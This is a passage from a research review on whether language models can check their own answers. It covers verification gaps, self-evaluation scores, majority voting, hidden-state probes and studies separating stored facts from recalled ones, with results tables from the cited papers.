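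Other researchers use the same term for nearly the opposite quantity, which falls rather than rises as the checker improves. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the gap as the share of questions with at least one right sample, minus the share on which the verifier picks a right one. In the prize example, the checker with a faint memory for names gains 2 points over a random pick but has a gap of 8 points under this definition, because it gets 52 questions right out of a possible 60.

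On grade-school maths, the relative gap grew with the computation used in pretraining, at least with the more reliable ways of asking for a verdict. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that computation. The absolute gap showed no such trend. These are the GSM8K results for the Qwen-2 models when they wrote out their reasoning and scored each sample from 1 to 10, and the filter kept scores of 8 or more.

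| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 points | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 points | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 points | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 points | 14.3% |

The largest model removed a greater share of its errors than the 1.5-billion-parameter model did, but it had fewer errors to remove, so filtering improved its accuracy slightly less. The trend was also unreliable in models tuned to follow instructions.

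The result was different for factual questions. Song and colleagues used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and scored each sample by the probability of the word "Correct". They also used this method on GSM8K, so the two tasks can be compared directly. The table shows the gap when the filter keeps the top-scoring fifth of the samples for each question.

| Qwen-2 model | Gap on GSM8K | Accuracy on Natural Questions | Gap on Natural Questions |
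|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.3 points | 13.9% | 0.04 points |
| 7 billion | 4.7 points | 29.1% | 0.79 points |
| 72 billion | 2.4 points | 41.5% | 0.28 points |

A fixed cut-off at a probability of 0.8 did no better, with gaps between −0.05 and 0.02 points for these three models. Even the largest model got more than half of its factual answers wrong, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain this result. A few older models from other families lost a point or two when they filtered their answers.

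The result is strong evidence that one-word verdicts don't help these base models choose between their answers to a factual question. But Song and colleagues filter the samples within each question and then average over the questions, so the test doesn't reward a model for giving low scores to all 128 samples of a question it can't answer. That ability is the main thing a user would want from a model that can abstain. The paper also doesn't report results for written reasoning on the factual task, where it might at least have helped the models recall related facts.

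### The baseline of counting answers

Both studies compare the model's choices with a random sample, which is the easiest baseline to beat. A user could instead take the model's most likely answer, or sample several times and take the most common one.

The last two are closely related. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that, with enough samples, a majority vote selects the answer the model is most likely to give. For the model that answers Sugeno (correctly) with a probability of 50%, Hinton 30% and Hopfield 20%, one random sample is right half the time. The most common of five samples, with ties broken at random, is right about 61% of the time, and the most common of 50 is right about 95% of the time. If the probabilities for Sugeno and Hinton were swapped, a random sample would be right 30% of the time, but a vote over enough samples would almost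 always return Hinton.

Voting among a model's answers helps when the right answer is already the most common one and hurts otherwise. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) measured this on GSM8K questions where the model's 32 samples included both right and wrong answers. When most samples were right, voting raised accuracy from 85% for a random sample to 99.7%. When right samples were in the minority, it lowered accuracy from 22% to 19%. A self-check is worth using only if it finds right answers in the second group without losing too many in the first.

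The most likely text also doesn't always contain the most likely answer. In the same GSM8K experiment, picking the complete solution with the highest probability gave the right answer 63% of the time, compared with 75% for a majority vote. Many different solutions can lead to the same number, so finding the most likely answer requires adding up their probabilities. This makes much less difference when the answer is a two-word name.

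The Natural Questions result looks worse for self-checks when compared with voting. Favoring a model's most common answers would normally beat a random sample by a few points, and using the model's verdicts in Song and colleagues' test gained less than that.

Direct repeats of these experiments on the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test on factual questions in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, using two open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before it writes its answer, to predict whether that answer would be right. They then picked the sampled answer with the highest probe score, rather than asking the model to choose.

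For Qwen3-14B, this raised accuracy over the average sample from 72.9% to 77.2% on TriviaQA, from 44.0% to 46.3% on a version of Natural Questions, and from 6.6% to 7.6% on SimpleQA Verified. These gains are about as large as the larger ones in Jiang and colleagues' study. But a majority vote did almost exactly as well, including when Xi and colleagues drew 32 samples per question. A perfect judge would have done far better than either, because the samples often included right answers that neither method selected.

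On TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC for Qwen was about 0.95 when the researchers pooled the answers to all the questions, but only 0.65 among answers to the same question, no better than counting how often each answer appeared. The probe had mostly learned which questions the model could answer. Asked for the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, Qwen once answered York and stated 85% confidence. The probe lowered this to 66%, which is more sensible for a wrong answer but doesn't identify the right one, Glasgow.

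Xi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen to state the probe's scores as its own confidence, which is closer to a self-check. With 16 sampled answers per TriviaQA question, a vote that weighted each answer by its stated confidence scored 1.3 points higher than picking the answer with the highest confidence, even though the confidence was well calibrated. The weighted vote also beat a plain majority vote by 0.5 points, but the margin of error for that difference includes zero.

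A model's prompted verdicts on its own answers can be worse than chance. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) computed P(True) for about 190,000 answers sampled from Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The AUROC was 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. The quarter of answers with the highest P(True) were right 32% of the time, against 35% for all answers, so for a model like this one, choosing by P(True) would be worse than choosing at random. This is only one very small model, though, and Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) improves with size.

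## Tests of whether models understand what they generate

Models gain little when they choose among their own answers to factual questions, possibly because they can produce good answers without understanding them. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on stories, dialogues, sums and abstract concepts, so the results don't apply directly to recalled facts.

### The Generative AI Paradox

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, start from the observation that models can write or draw as well as skilled people, yet make mistakes about such work that few people would make. Someone who can write a good summary can normally also tell a good summary from a bad one. Their hypothesis is that this link is weaker in models. If $g$ measures how well someone generates on a task $t$ and $u$ measures how well they understand,

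$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a reasonably large margin. A person who generates as well as the model should understand clearly better than the model does.

The hypothesis compares models with people, so it can hold even when a model judges answers better than it generates them. Suppose a person and a model both write acceptable answers to 80% of questions. If the person picks the right answer from a list 97% of the time and the model 88%, the hypothesis holds for any margin below 9 points.

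West and colleagues tested understanding in two ways. In the selective test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote responses for 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarising, common sense and inference. The models then picked the correct response from a set of candidates. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model wrote better responses than people did but was worse than people at picking the correct one. Both models showed this pattern on seven datasets.

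The human scores for writing and choosing come from different people. Crowd workers took the choosing test, while the writing score is the share of the datasets' human-written reference answers that workers judged correct. The experiment therefore compares group averages and does not match each model with individuals who write equally well.

In the image tests, Midjourney generated pictures from text prompts, and separate image-matching models chose which of two pictures fitted a prompt. The table gives the best result among eight such models for each set of prompts.

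| Prompts | Midjourney's success | Best model at choosing | People at choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85.0% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| PaintSkill | 80.4% | 85.4% | 99.3% |
| T2ICompBench | 71.2% | 88.0% | 97.0% |
| DrawBench | 62.6% | 84.5% | 100% |

In every row, the models' scores for choosing are higher than Midjourney's scores for drawing but lower than people's scores. Guessing between two pictures gives 50%, so the first two columns aren't directly comparable. These results also don't show how well a model checks its own work, because one program drew the pictures and another judged them.

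The choice of wrong candidates again made a large difference. When GPT-4 had to pick the correct summary of a document, it was right every time if the wrong candidates summarised other documents, but only 19% of the time if they contained subtle errors. People stayed accurate on both. Style may explain part of the drop, since GPT-4 had written the summaries with subtle errors and a person had written the correct one. The researchers produced these errors by swapping names or other details in the source material and having GPT-4 write from the altered version. Even the crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's writing to people's.

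In the interrogative test, a model answers questions about a text it has just written. For example, it writes an article to fit a summary, then tries to pick that summary from several candidates. West and colleagues used only texts that people had judged acceptable. Both models they tested made frequent errors, and people answered the same questions more accurately. The researchers did not test people on their own writing, but assumed that people would answer almost perfectly.

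Some of the example errors are debatable. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends building a house, and said that the plumbing seemed to go in after the walls and roof. The researchers marked this wrong because pipes normally run inside walls, but the story mentions the walls and roof before the plumbing.

One writing task gave the opposite result. GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its text met exact constraints than at meeting them. For example, the researchers asked it for a ten-word sentence with "soft", "beach" and "math" as the third, seventh and tenth words. This gap is the computational kind, since checking the text only requires counting words.

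Most of these tasks give the model the relevant dialogue, document or story, so an error means that it misread the text or reasoned badly about it. A model that checks whether Hinton won the 2010 award has no such text, so an error is more likely to come from what it has stored. The comparison with people also matters less for a self-check, because a model that judges worse than a person can still filter its answers usefully if it rejects enough of its own mistakes.

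### How often models agree with themselves

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a measure that needs no human baseline. The measure is how often a model agrees with its own answer when asked to validate it.

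A model that approves everything would always agree with itself, so Li and colleagues added randomness. On some tasks, they had the model write both correct and incorrect answers and then judge them. On TriviaQA, the model wrote one correct and one misleading answer to each question without looking anything up, then saw the two in random order and had to pick the correct one. They call the model consistent if it picks the answer it had offered as correct, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time.

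| Model | TriviaQA | Arithmetic | Average over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.6% | 67.7% | 79.1% |
| text-davinci-003 | 86.9% | 84.4% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca-30B | 79.9% | 53.9% | 59.9% |

The high scores on trivia do not show that the models can catch their factual errors. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Hinton won the 2010 Rosenblatt Award. Asked for a correct and a misleading answer, it writes "Hinton" and "Sugeno", and then picks Hinton. Its choice is consistent with the answer it gave as correct, but that answer is wrong. The model was also asked to make the misleading answer false, so the test is closer to spotting planted falsehoods than to checking its own claims.

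If a model were perfectly consistent, a self-check would be useless because the model would accept all its own answers. The check helps only if the model rejects its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Li and colleagues found some difference of this kind on trivia, where consistent answers scored 10% higher than inconsistent ones. If that means 10 percentage points for Alpaca-30B, which answered 66.3% of questions correctly, then about 68% of its consistent answers and 58% of its inconsistent ones were right. Keeping only the consistent answers would raise accuracy by two points but discard a fifth of the answers, most of them right.

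The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca-30B to be more consistent, training it only on pairs of answers and verdicts that agreed. They ran three rounds of this without an answer key. Average consistency rose from 65% to 94%. They report average gains of 14% for the generator and 6.5% for the validator, but the gains on TriviaQA were much smaller.

| TriviaQA measure | Before | After three rounds |
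|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 79.9% | 96.4% |
| Accuracy when answering | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy when validating | 65.4% | 69.6% |

If these figures describe the same questions, the trained model was wrong on 32.5% of them but disagreed with itself on only 3.6%, so it was wrong without disagreeing with itself on at least 28.9%. Before training, that minimum was 13.6%. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because exact-match grading can mark a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently. Training on all the model's output, without filtering for agreement, gave slightly higher accuracy (68.4%).

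Li and colleagues explain that filtering for agreement improves both the generator and the validator when each has strengths the other lacks, as seems to happen in arithmetic. If one is much stronger, only the weaker one can learn from the other. On trivia, the validator improved but the generator barely did.

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, use a stricter measure of agreement. They compare a model's scores as generator and as validator over a whole set of candidate answers, including answers the model would rarely give. With $p(y)$ as the probability of the first token of answer $y$, the two scores are

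$$\ell_G(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}, \qquad \ell_V(y) = \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})},$$

and the measure is the correlation between them. The small model Gemma-2-2B replied "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of". In the other direction, its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", although it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

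Training the validator to rank answers as the generator does raised the correlation by an average of 0.318, but it sometimes made the model's verdicts or generation worse. On a test of categories like the poodle example, Gemma's correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.94, but the AUROC of its verdicts fell from 0.97 to 0.94. On a word-substitution task, the correlation also rose, but the model almost entirely stopped ranking acceptable words near the top when generating.

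*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) describes training in the opposite direction, which moves the generator's ranking towards the validator's. The method first corrects the generator's scores for word frequency, since a common word can be a likely continuation without being a better answer. In the best case, the AUROC of the generator's scores was 7.3 points higher than with the strongest earlier method, and the validator did not get worse. This gain suggests that the validator had information the generator was not using, though the gain may not extend to obscure facts.

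### Judging answers to trivia questions

A model that can answer a question should be able to recognise a wrong answer to it. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh et al., 2024) tested this closed-book on 905 TriviaQA questions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 answered 79%, 88% and 66% of the questions correctly. Each then judged answers from the other two and from Vicuna-13b, a smaller open model that got 46% right. The last row of the table shows roughly what a judge would score if it gave every answer the same verdict, using whichever verdict is right more often.

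| Judge | GPT-3.5's answers | GPT-4's answers | PaLM-2's answers | Vicuna's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | – | 78% | 77% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | – | 87% | 64% |
| PaLM-2 | 79% | 79% | – | 52% |
| Same verdict every time | 79% | 88% | 66% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored lower on average when judging answers than when answering questions themselves. Oh and colleagues attribute this largely to Vicuna's poor answers, and on answers from the other models the judges scored about as well as they had when answering. But only GPT-4 clearly did better on every set of answers than it would have by giving them all the same verdict. GPT-3.5 would have scored higher on GPT-4's answers by accepting them all.

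Vicuna often added made-up questions to its answers, and the judges labeled these replies inconsistently. Some of the low scores in the last column may therefore reflect difficulty in grading these replies rather than in judging whether a fact is true.

The next table covers only questions that the judge had answered correctly itself. The rates follow from the counts that Oh and colleagues report.

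| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 32% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 80% | 79% |
| PaLM-2 | 91% | 16% | 53% |

PaLM-2 accepted 84% of the wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly, so it failed to apply knowledge it had. A judge could avoid many of these mistakes by answering the question first and comparing its answer with the one being judged. This doesn't help when a model checks its own answer, because if it gives the same wrong answer again, the two will match.

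Oh and colleagues also looked at questions that the judge had answered wrongly and another model had answered correctly. The judges accepted between 73% and 89% of these correct answers. This may mean that models can recognize right answers they failed to give, but showing that would require knowing how often they accepted wrong answers to the same questions. PaLM-2, which had the highest rate, also accepted most wrong answers elsewhere.

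GPT-4 failed to label about 8% of its own correct answers as correct, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5 and 4% for PaLM-2. Most of GPT-3.5's failures were "I don't know" replies, which the instructions allowed. Treating those replies as rejections would discard many correct answers, while forcing a choice between "correct" and "incorrect" might keep them.

### Whether models recognise their own examples

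In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) study concepts, such as the haiku or the sunk cost fallacy. They exclude single facts, such as the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth, because no general rule follows from them. They argue that people who define a concept correctly can usually apply it, so exams can test their understanding with a few questions. If a model answers those questions correctly but misapplies the concept, they call its understanding "potemkin", after the sham villages.

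Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94% of their definitions were correct. On the concepts they had defined correctly, the models misclassified about 28% of examples and failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to write or edit an example. The paper reports the misclassification rate as 0.55 because it doubles error rates on yes/no tasks, so that random guessing scores 1.

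In another experiment, closer to a self-check, nine models each wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept. In a separate query, the researchers showed each model its own texts and asked whether each one was an example of the concept. The models contradicted their earlier labels about 11% of the time. The rate was about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but more than 30% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than guessing.

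When a model's judgment contradicts its own output, the contradiction doesn't show which of the two is wrong. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes lines that don't rhyme as required, and then says that they don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues present this as a failure of understanding, but GPT-4o judged its own lines correctly. A model that approved the bad rhyme would look more coherent but be less useful as a checker.

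They also had models write new questions related to benchmark questions they had answered correctly. The models answered the new questions, wrote subtly wrong versions of the answers, and graded both. Their grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding because it misses errors that a model makes in both answering and grading. However, the count also includes cases where a model fails to introduce an error when asked and then rightly grades the answer as correct. This failure to follow an instruction may have little to do with understanding the concept.

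A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them, and that the researchers didn't measure a human error rate. Both objections weaken the claim that people would not fail in the same way, but they don't affect the rate at which models contradict themselves. The post also criticises the researchers for doubling error rates, but mistakenly halves the figures for writing and editing, which they had not doubled.

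*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the work to 491 concepts and ten models, most of them newer, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 at recognising their own valid examples and 0.67 at recognising their own invalid ones.

The researchers then compared the models' consistency with how often they reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for benchmark performance. The association is tentative because there were only ten models, but it would be expected if models apply the same misconceptions when they write and when they review.

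### Knowledge, instructions and format

Multiple-choice wording explains some of these failures. In one test, Mancoridis and Hitzig had a model rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then solve it. On the same chance-corrected scale, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, GPT-5.1 0.20 and GPT-5.2 0.13, although all three scored at least 0.86 at recognising their own valid examples. The standard errors are large, between 0.16 and 0.21, and a model may sometimes have left a correct option among the choices. The result is still consistent with Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 finding that their models had trouble with "none of the above".

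In the poodle example, format has a different effect. "Mammal" is a true answer but an unusual way to finish the sentence, so its low probability reflects how people write more than what the model has stored. A low generation score and a "Yes" from the validator can therefore be consistent with the same knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues note that other researchers describe a "task demand gap" between producing an answer and choosing one.

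Models sometimes fail because they answer without working through the problem. On a task that required adjusting a sum to reach a target, Alpaca-30B's consistency was 50%, which is chance. It rose to 71% when Li and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning.

A researcher could separate these causes by asking about the same fact in different ways. If a model accepts Sugeno in a true/false question but picks Hinton from a list, or changes its choice when the options are reordered, the format is affecting its answer. If it confirms Hinton however the question is asked, it has probably learned the wrong fact or learned only that Hinton is a plausible name. Better prompts might help with the format problem but not with missing or incorrect knowledge.

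Test format can't explain all of the weak results on factual self-checks. Song and colleagues' models judged each answer without a list of options, and Xi and colleagues' probe did not rely on verdicts stated in words.

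## Facts that models store but fail to produce

When a model answers "Hinton" to the question about the 2010 award, it may have stored nothing about the winner, or it may have stored Sugeno's name but failed to produce it. A self-check can at best reject Hinton in the first case, but it might also recognise Sugeno as the right answer in the second. Researchers have estimated how common the second case is by reading models' internal states and by testing whether models can complete the passage in which a fact originally appeared.

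### Ranking the answers to one question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put generation and verification on the same scale. They take a question $q$ with a set $A$ of right answers and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones, and use the model to give each answer a score $S$. The model's knowledge of the fact, $K$, is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

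$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right].$$

Random scores give a $K$ of about 0.5 for both generating and checking, so different chance levels can't create a gap between the two. $K$ also compares only answers to the same question, so a method can't raise its $K$ by separating easy questions from hard ones.

The study used about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each answered every question once by taking the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding), and then 1,000 more times at temperature 1. The reference answer was missing from the samples for 64% of questions, and in those cases the researchers added it to the candidate answers.

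They scored the candidates by generation probability, P(True), and the output of a probe trained to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer is right. One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores were as follows.

| Candidate | Right? | Generation probability | P(True) | Probe |
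|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Generation probability ranks Volvo above three wrong answers and Volvo Buses above none, which gives 3/8. P(True) ranks Volvo Buses above three wrong answers and ties it with BMW Group, and it ranks Volvo above two, which gives 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

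With a cut-off of 50%, neither P(True) nor the probe would work here as a self-check. Gemma usually answers BMW, and P(True) would accept that answer with a score of 94%. The probe would reject BMW, but it would also reject both right answers.

P(True) had a higher average $K$ than generation probability for every model and question type. This is some of the clearest evidence that models can verify real facts better than they generate them. The probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best other method. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, whose P(True) scores were already good.

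Gekhman and colleagues call this difference hidden knowledge, defined as information that an internal score captures better than any score based on the model's output probabilities. They could test only a few output-based scores, so a better prompt for checking answers might reveal some of what the probe found.

The advantage of P(True) can be consistent with Jiang and colleagues' finding that models barely beat a random pick among their own answers, because $K$ counts each distinct answer once, whether the model gave it 700 times or only once. Moving a rare right answer above dozens of rare wrong ones raises $K$ a lot, but it doesn't change which answer comes first if a common wrong answer still scores higher. In the Volvo example, P(True) moves Volvo Buses from near the bottom to joint first place, but a user who takes the top answer could still get BMW Group.

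### Choosing from a thousand samples

Gekhman and colleagues also measured how often the top-scored answer was right. The table averages the results over the three models.

| Answer chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random pick | 13.3% |
| Greedy answer | 21.2% |
| Most common sample | 22.0% |
| Highest generation probability | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the right answer added | 32.0% |
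| Perfect judge of the samples | 44.3% |

The probe beat a random pick by more than 10 points but beat the most probable answer by only 1.4. It chose a right answer on only about half of the questions where the samples contained one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of those right samples were lucky guesses, which the model would have no way to recognise. Their comparison leaves out P(True), so it doesn't show how well the models would have chosen using their own verdicts.

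Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the right answer to the candidates. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was still 7.2% under a stricter count, which included only questions where no wording of the right answer appeared in the samples and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

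Luck probably explains few of these cases. The models gave an average of roughly 200 distinct wrong answers to each spouse question, so a random ranking would seldom put the added answer first. This would happen more often on questions like the Volvo one, which had only four wrong candidates.

A bigger concern is that the added answers came from a database, while the model wrote the other candidates. The right answers used to train the probe all matched the database's wording, and the wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature, which produces odder text. The probe could therefore have learned to favor tidy, standard names. Researchers could test this by adding a wrong answer from the same database, such as someone else's spouse, and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

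### What a probe detects

The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, and the researchers removed overlaps between these and the test questions. The probe can't have memorised the test answers, so any success on the test must come from information in the model, though that information need not be about truth.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) found that a probe's performance depends on which token it reads. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the probe works best when it reads "Hartford". On TriviaQA, a probe for Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.85 at the answer itself and 0.71 at the last token of the response, compared with 0.66 for ordinary P(True). But a probe that read the end of the question, before the model had written anything, scored 0.76. Much of the signal therefore concerns whether the model can answer the question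 at all, as with P(IK).

In experiments with 12 models, *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) finds that part of a probe's signal comes from key words in the question and part from the generated answer.

Gekhman and colleagues designed their probe to pick up information about the answer rather than the question. They trained it mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing a right answer to each question with a wrong one. In ordinary training examples, right answers would come mainly from questions the model can answer and wrong ones mainly from questions it can't, so a probe could succeed by telling the questions apart. Their design may be why their probe beat a majority vote by 1.7 points, while Xi and colleagues' probe, which read the model's state before it wrote the answer, only matched one.

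Orgad and colleagues report much larger gains from using a probe to choose among 30 samples, reaching 30 to 40 points on TriviaQA questions where the model was mostly wrong, alternated between a right and a wrong answer, or gave many different answers. The gain was minimal where the model was mostly right. Because the researchers sorted questions by how often the model had answered correctly, its usual answer was bound to do badly in the mostly wrong group. The gains show that the probe can find right answers in that group, but they don't apply to an average question.

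Errors based on a strong association are harder to detect. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that links Barack Obama with Chicago. It may use that link to say correctly that he studied there, or wrongly that he was born there. To find such errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. They classed an error as associated with the subject if blocking this flow changed the output probabilities more than it did on average for right answers.

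Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Existing detection methods had AUROCs of about 0.48 to 0.69 on the associated errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on the rest. After training to refuse, the model had a refusal rate of 82% on unassociated errors and 33% on associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether the result is true.

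Some of the overlap follows from how the researchers chose the errors, since they selected those that depended on the subject as heavily as right answers do. However, right answers and associated errors also responded similarly to other changes to the models' internal states, which the researchers had not used for sorting. Naming Hinton as the winner of a prize associated with neural networks could easily be an associated error.

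A probe that detected truth in general should also work on material unlike its training data. Orgad and colleagues tested this across ten datasets and found that their probes rarely did better on a new dataset than a score based on the model's output probabilities, except when the training task and the new task required similar skills, such as recalling facts. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common, and that combining several probes didn't make them work reliably on other tasks.

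*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) was more favorable, finding that probes trained on simple statements also worked well on logical variations of those statements and on short question answering. The paper acknowledges that the probes may partly track what people widely believe, and that it is unclear whether models, when answering, use the information the probes detect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tries to reconcile the conflicting findings by proposing that models contain some signals of truth that apply broadly and others that apply in only one domain.

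Poor transfer is a limited problem for *Inside-Out*, which trained and tested its probe on the same four types of question. A more serious problem is that true answers also tend to be familiar or likely. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that finding out what a probe measures requires test cases where the properties it might be measuring don't coincide. The Volvo question is one such case, because the probe gave its highest score to an answer the model almost never generates. This suggests that the probe isn't simply measuring likelihood, at least on that question.

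*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) uses no labelled true and false statements. It shows a model several candidate answers and reads from the model's internal states which one it recognises. Across eight models, balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models didn't know and 0.25 by chance. When unlearning removed a fact from a model, recognition fell to the level of an unknown question, so the signal seems to depend on stored facts. But the method is aimed at models that hide answers they know, not models that fail to recall them.

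### Completing the original passage

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models by checking what they could produce with a lot of help, without reading their internal states. They graded more than four million responses from 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

For example, the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. To test whether a model has stored this fact, the researchers give it the start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name. The model either completes the sentence or answers a question placed after the passage. To test whether it can recall the fact without the passage, they ask it for the bassist's name in two direct questions and for the band's name in two reverse questions.

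The model gives eight responses to each question $q$, and $g(q)$ is the share that are right, leaving out those that can't be graded clearly. If $E_f$ contains the two tests with the passage and $Q_f$ the four questions without it, then

$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in E_f, \qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f.$$

The tests for encoding never allow thinking (written reasoning before the answer), because it could let a model work out a fact it had not stored. The questions that omit the passage are asked both with and without thinking. Each fact falls into one of five profiles based on the results. The last four columns give the percentage of facts in each profile.

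| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

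The strongest models encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, although GPT-5.2 encoded only 92%. Gemini 3 Pro could not directly recall 26% of the facts even though it had encoded them, and for GPT-5 the share was 34%. Among the Gemma models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell steeply with size. Recall failures became more common because the larger models had encoded more facts that they could fail to recall.

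The two definitions make some of this gap inevitable. A model that passed each test independently on 90% of facts would pass at least one of the two encoding tests on 99% of facts but all four knowledge tests on only 66%, even though it did equally well with and without the passage. Real results aren't independent, but requiring four passes rather than one still widens the gap. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. A user who asked only direct questions would therefore see about half as many recall failures as the four-test definition implies.

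The passage may also help a model guess the answer. The Love and Money passage names the guitarist, drummer and keyboardist before asking for the bassist, so a model that remembers the band's members only needs to name the missing one. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages evidently don't reveal the answers, but a larger model could still make better use of the clues. Developers are likely to include Wikipedia in training data, so the high encoding rates may not hold for facts from less prominent sources.

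### Rare facts and reverse questions

The models had encoded most facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages but often failed to recall them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% from the popular pages and 63.3% from the unpopular ones. Earlier researchers often attributed errors on rare facts to missing knowledge. That explanation still fits the smaller models, which had much larger gaps in encoding. All the facts came from Wikipedia, so these results don't cover facts that hardly appear in training data.

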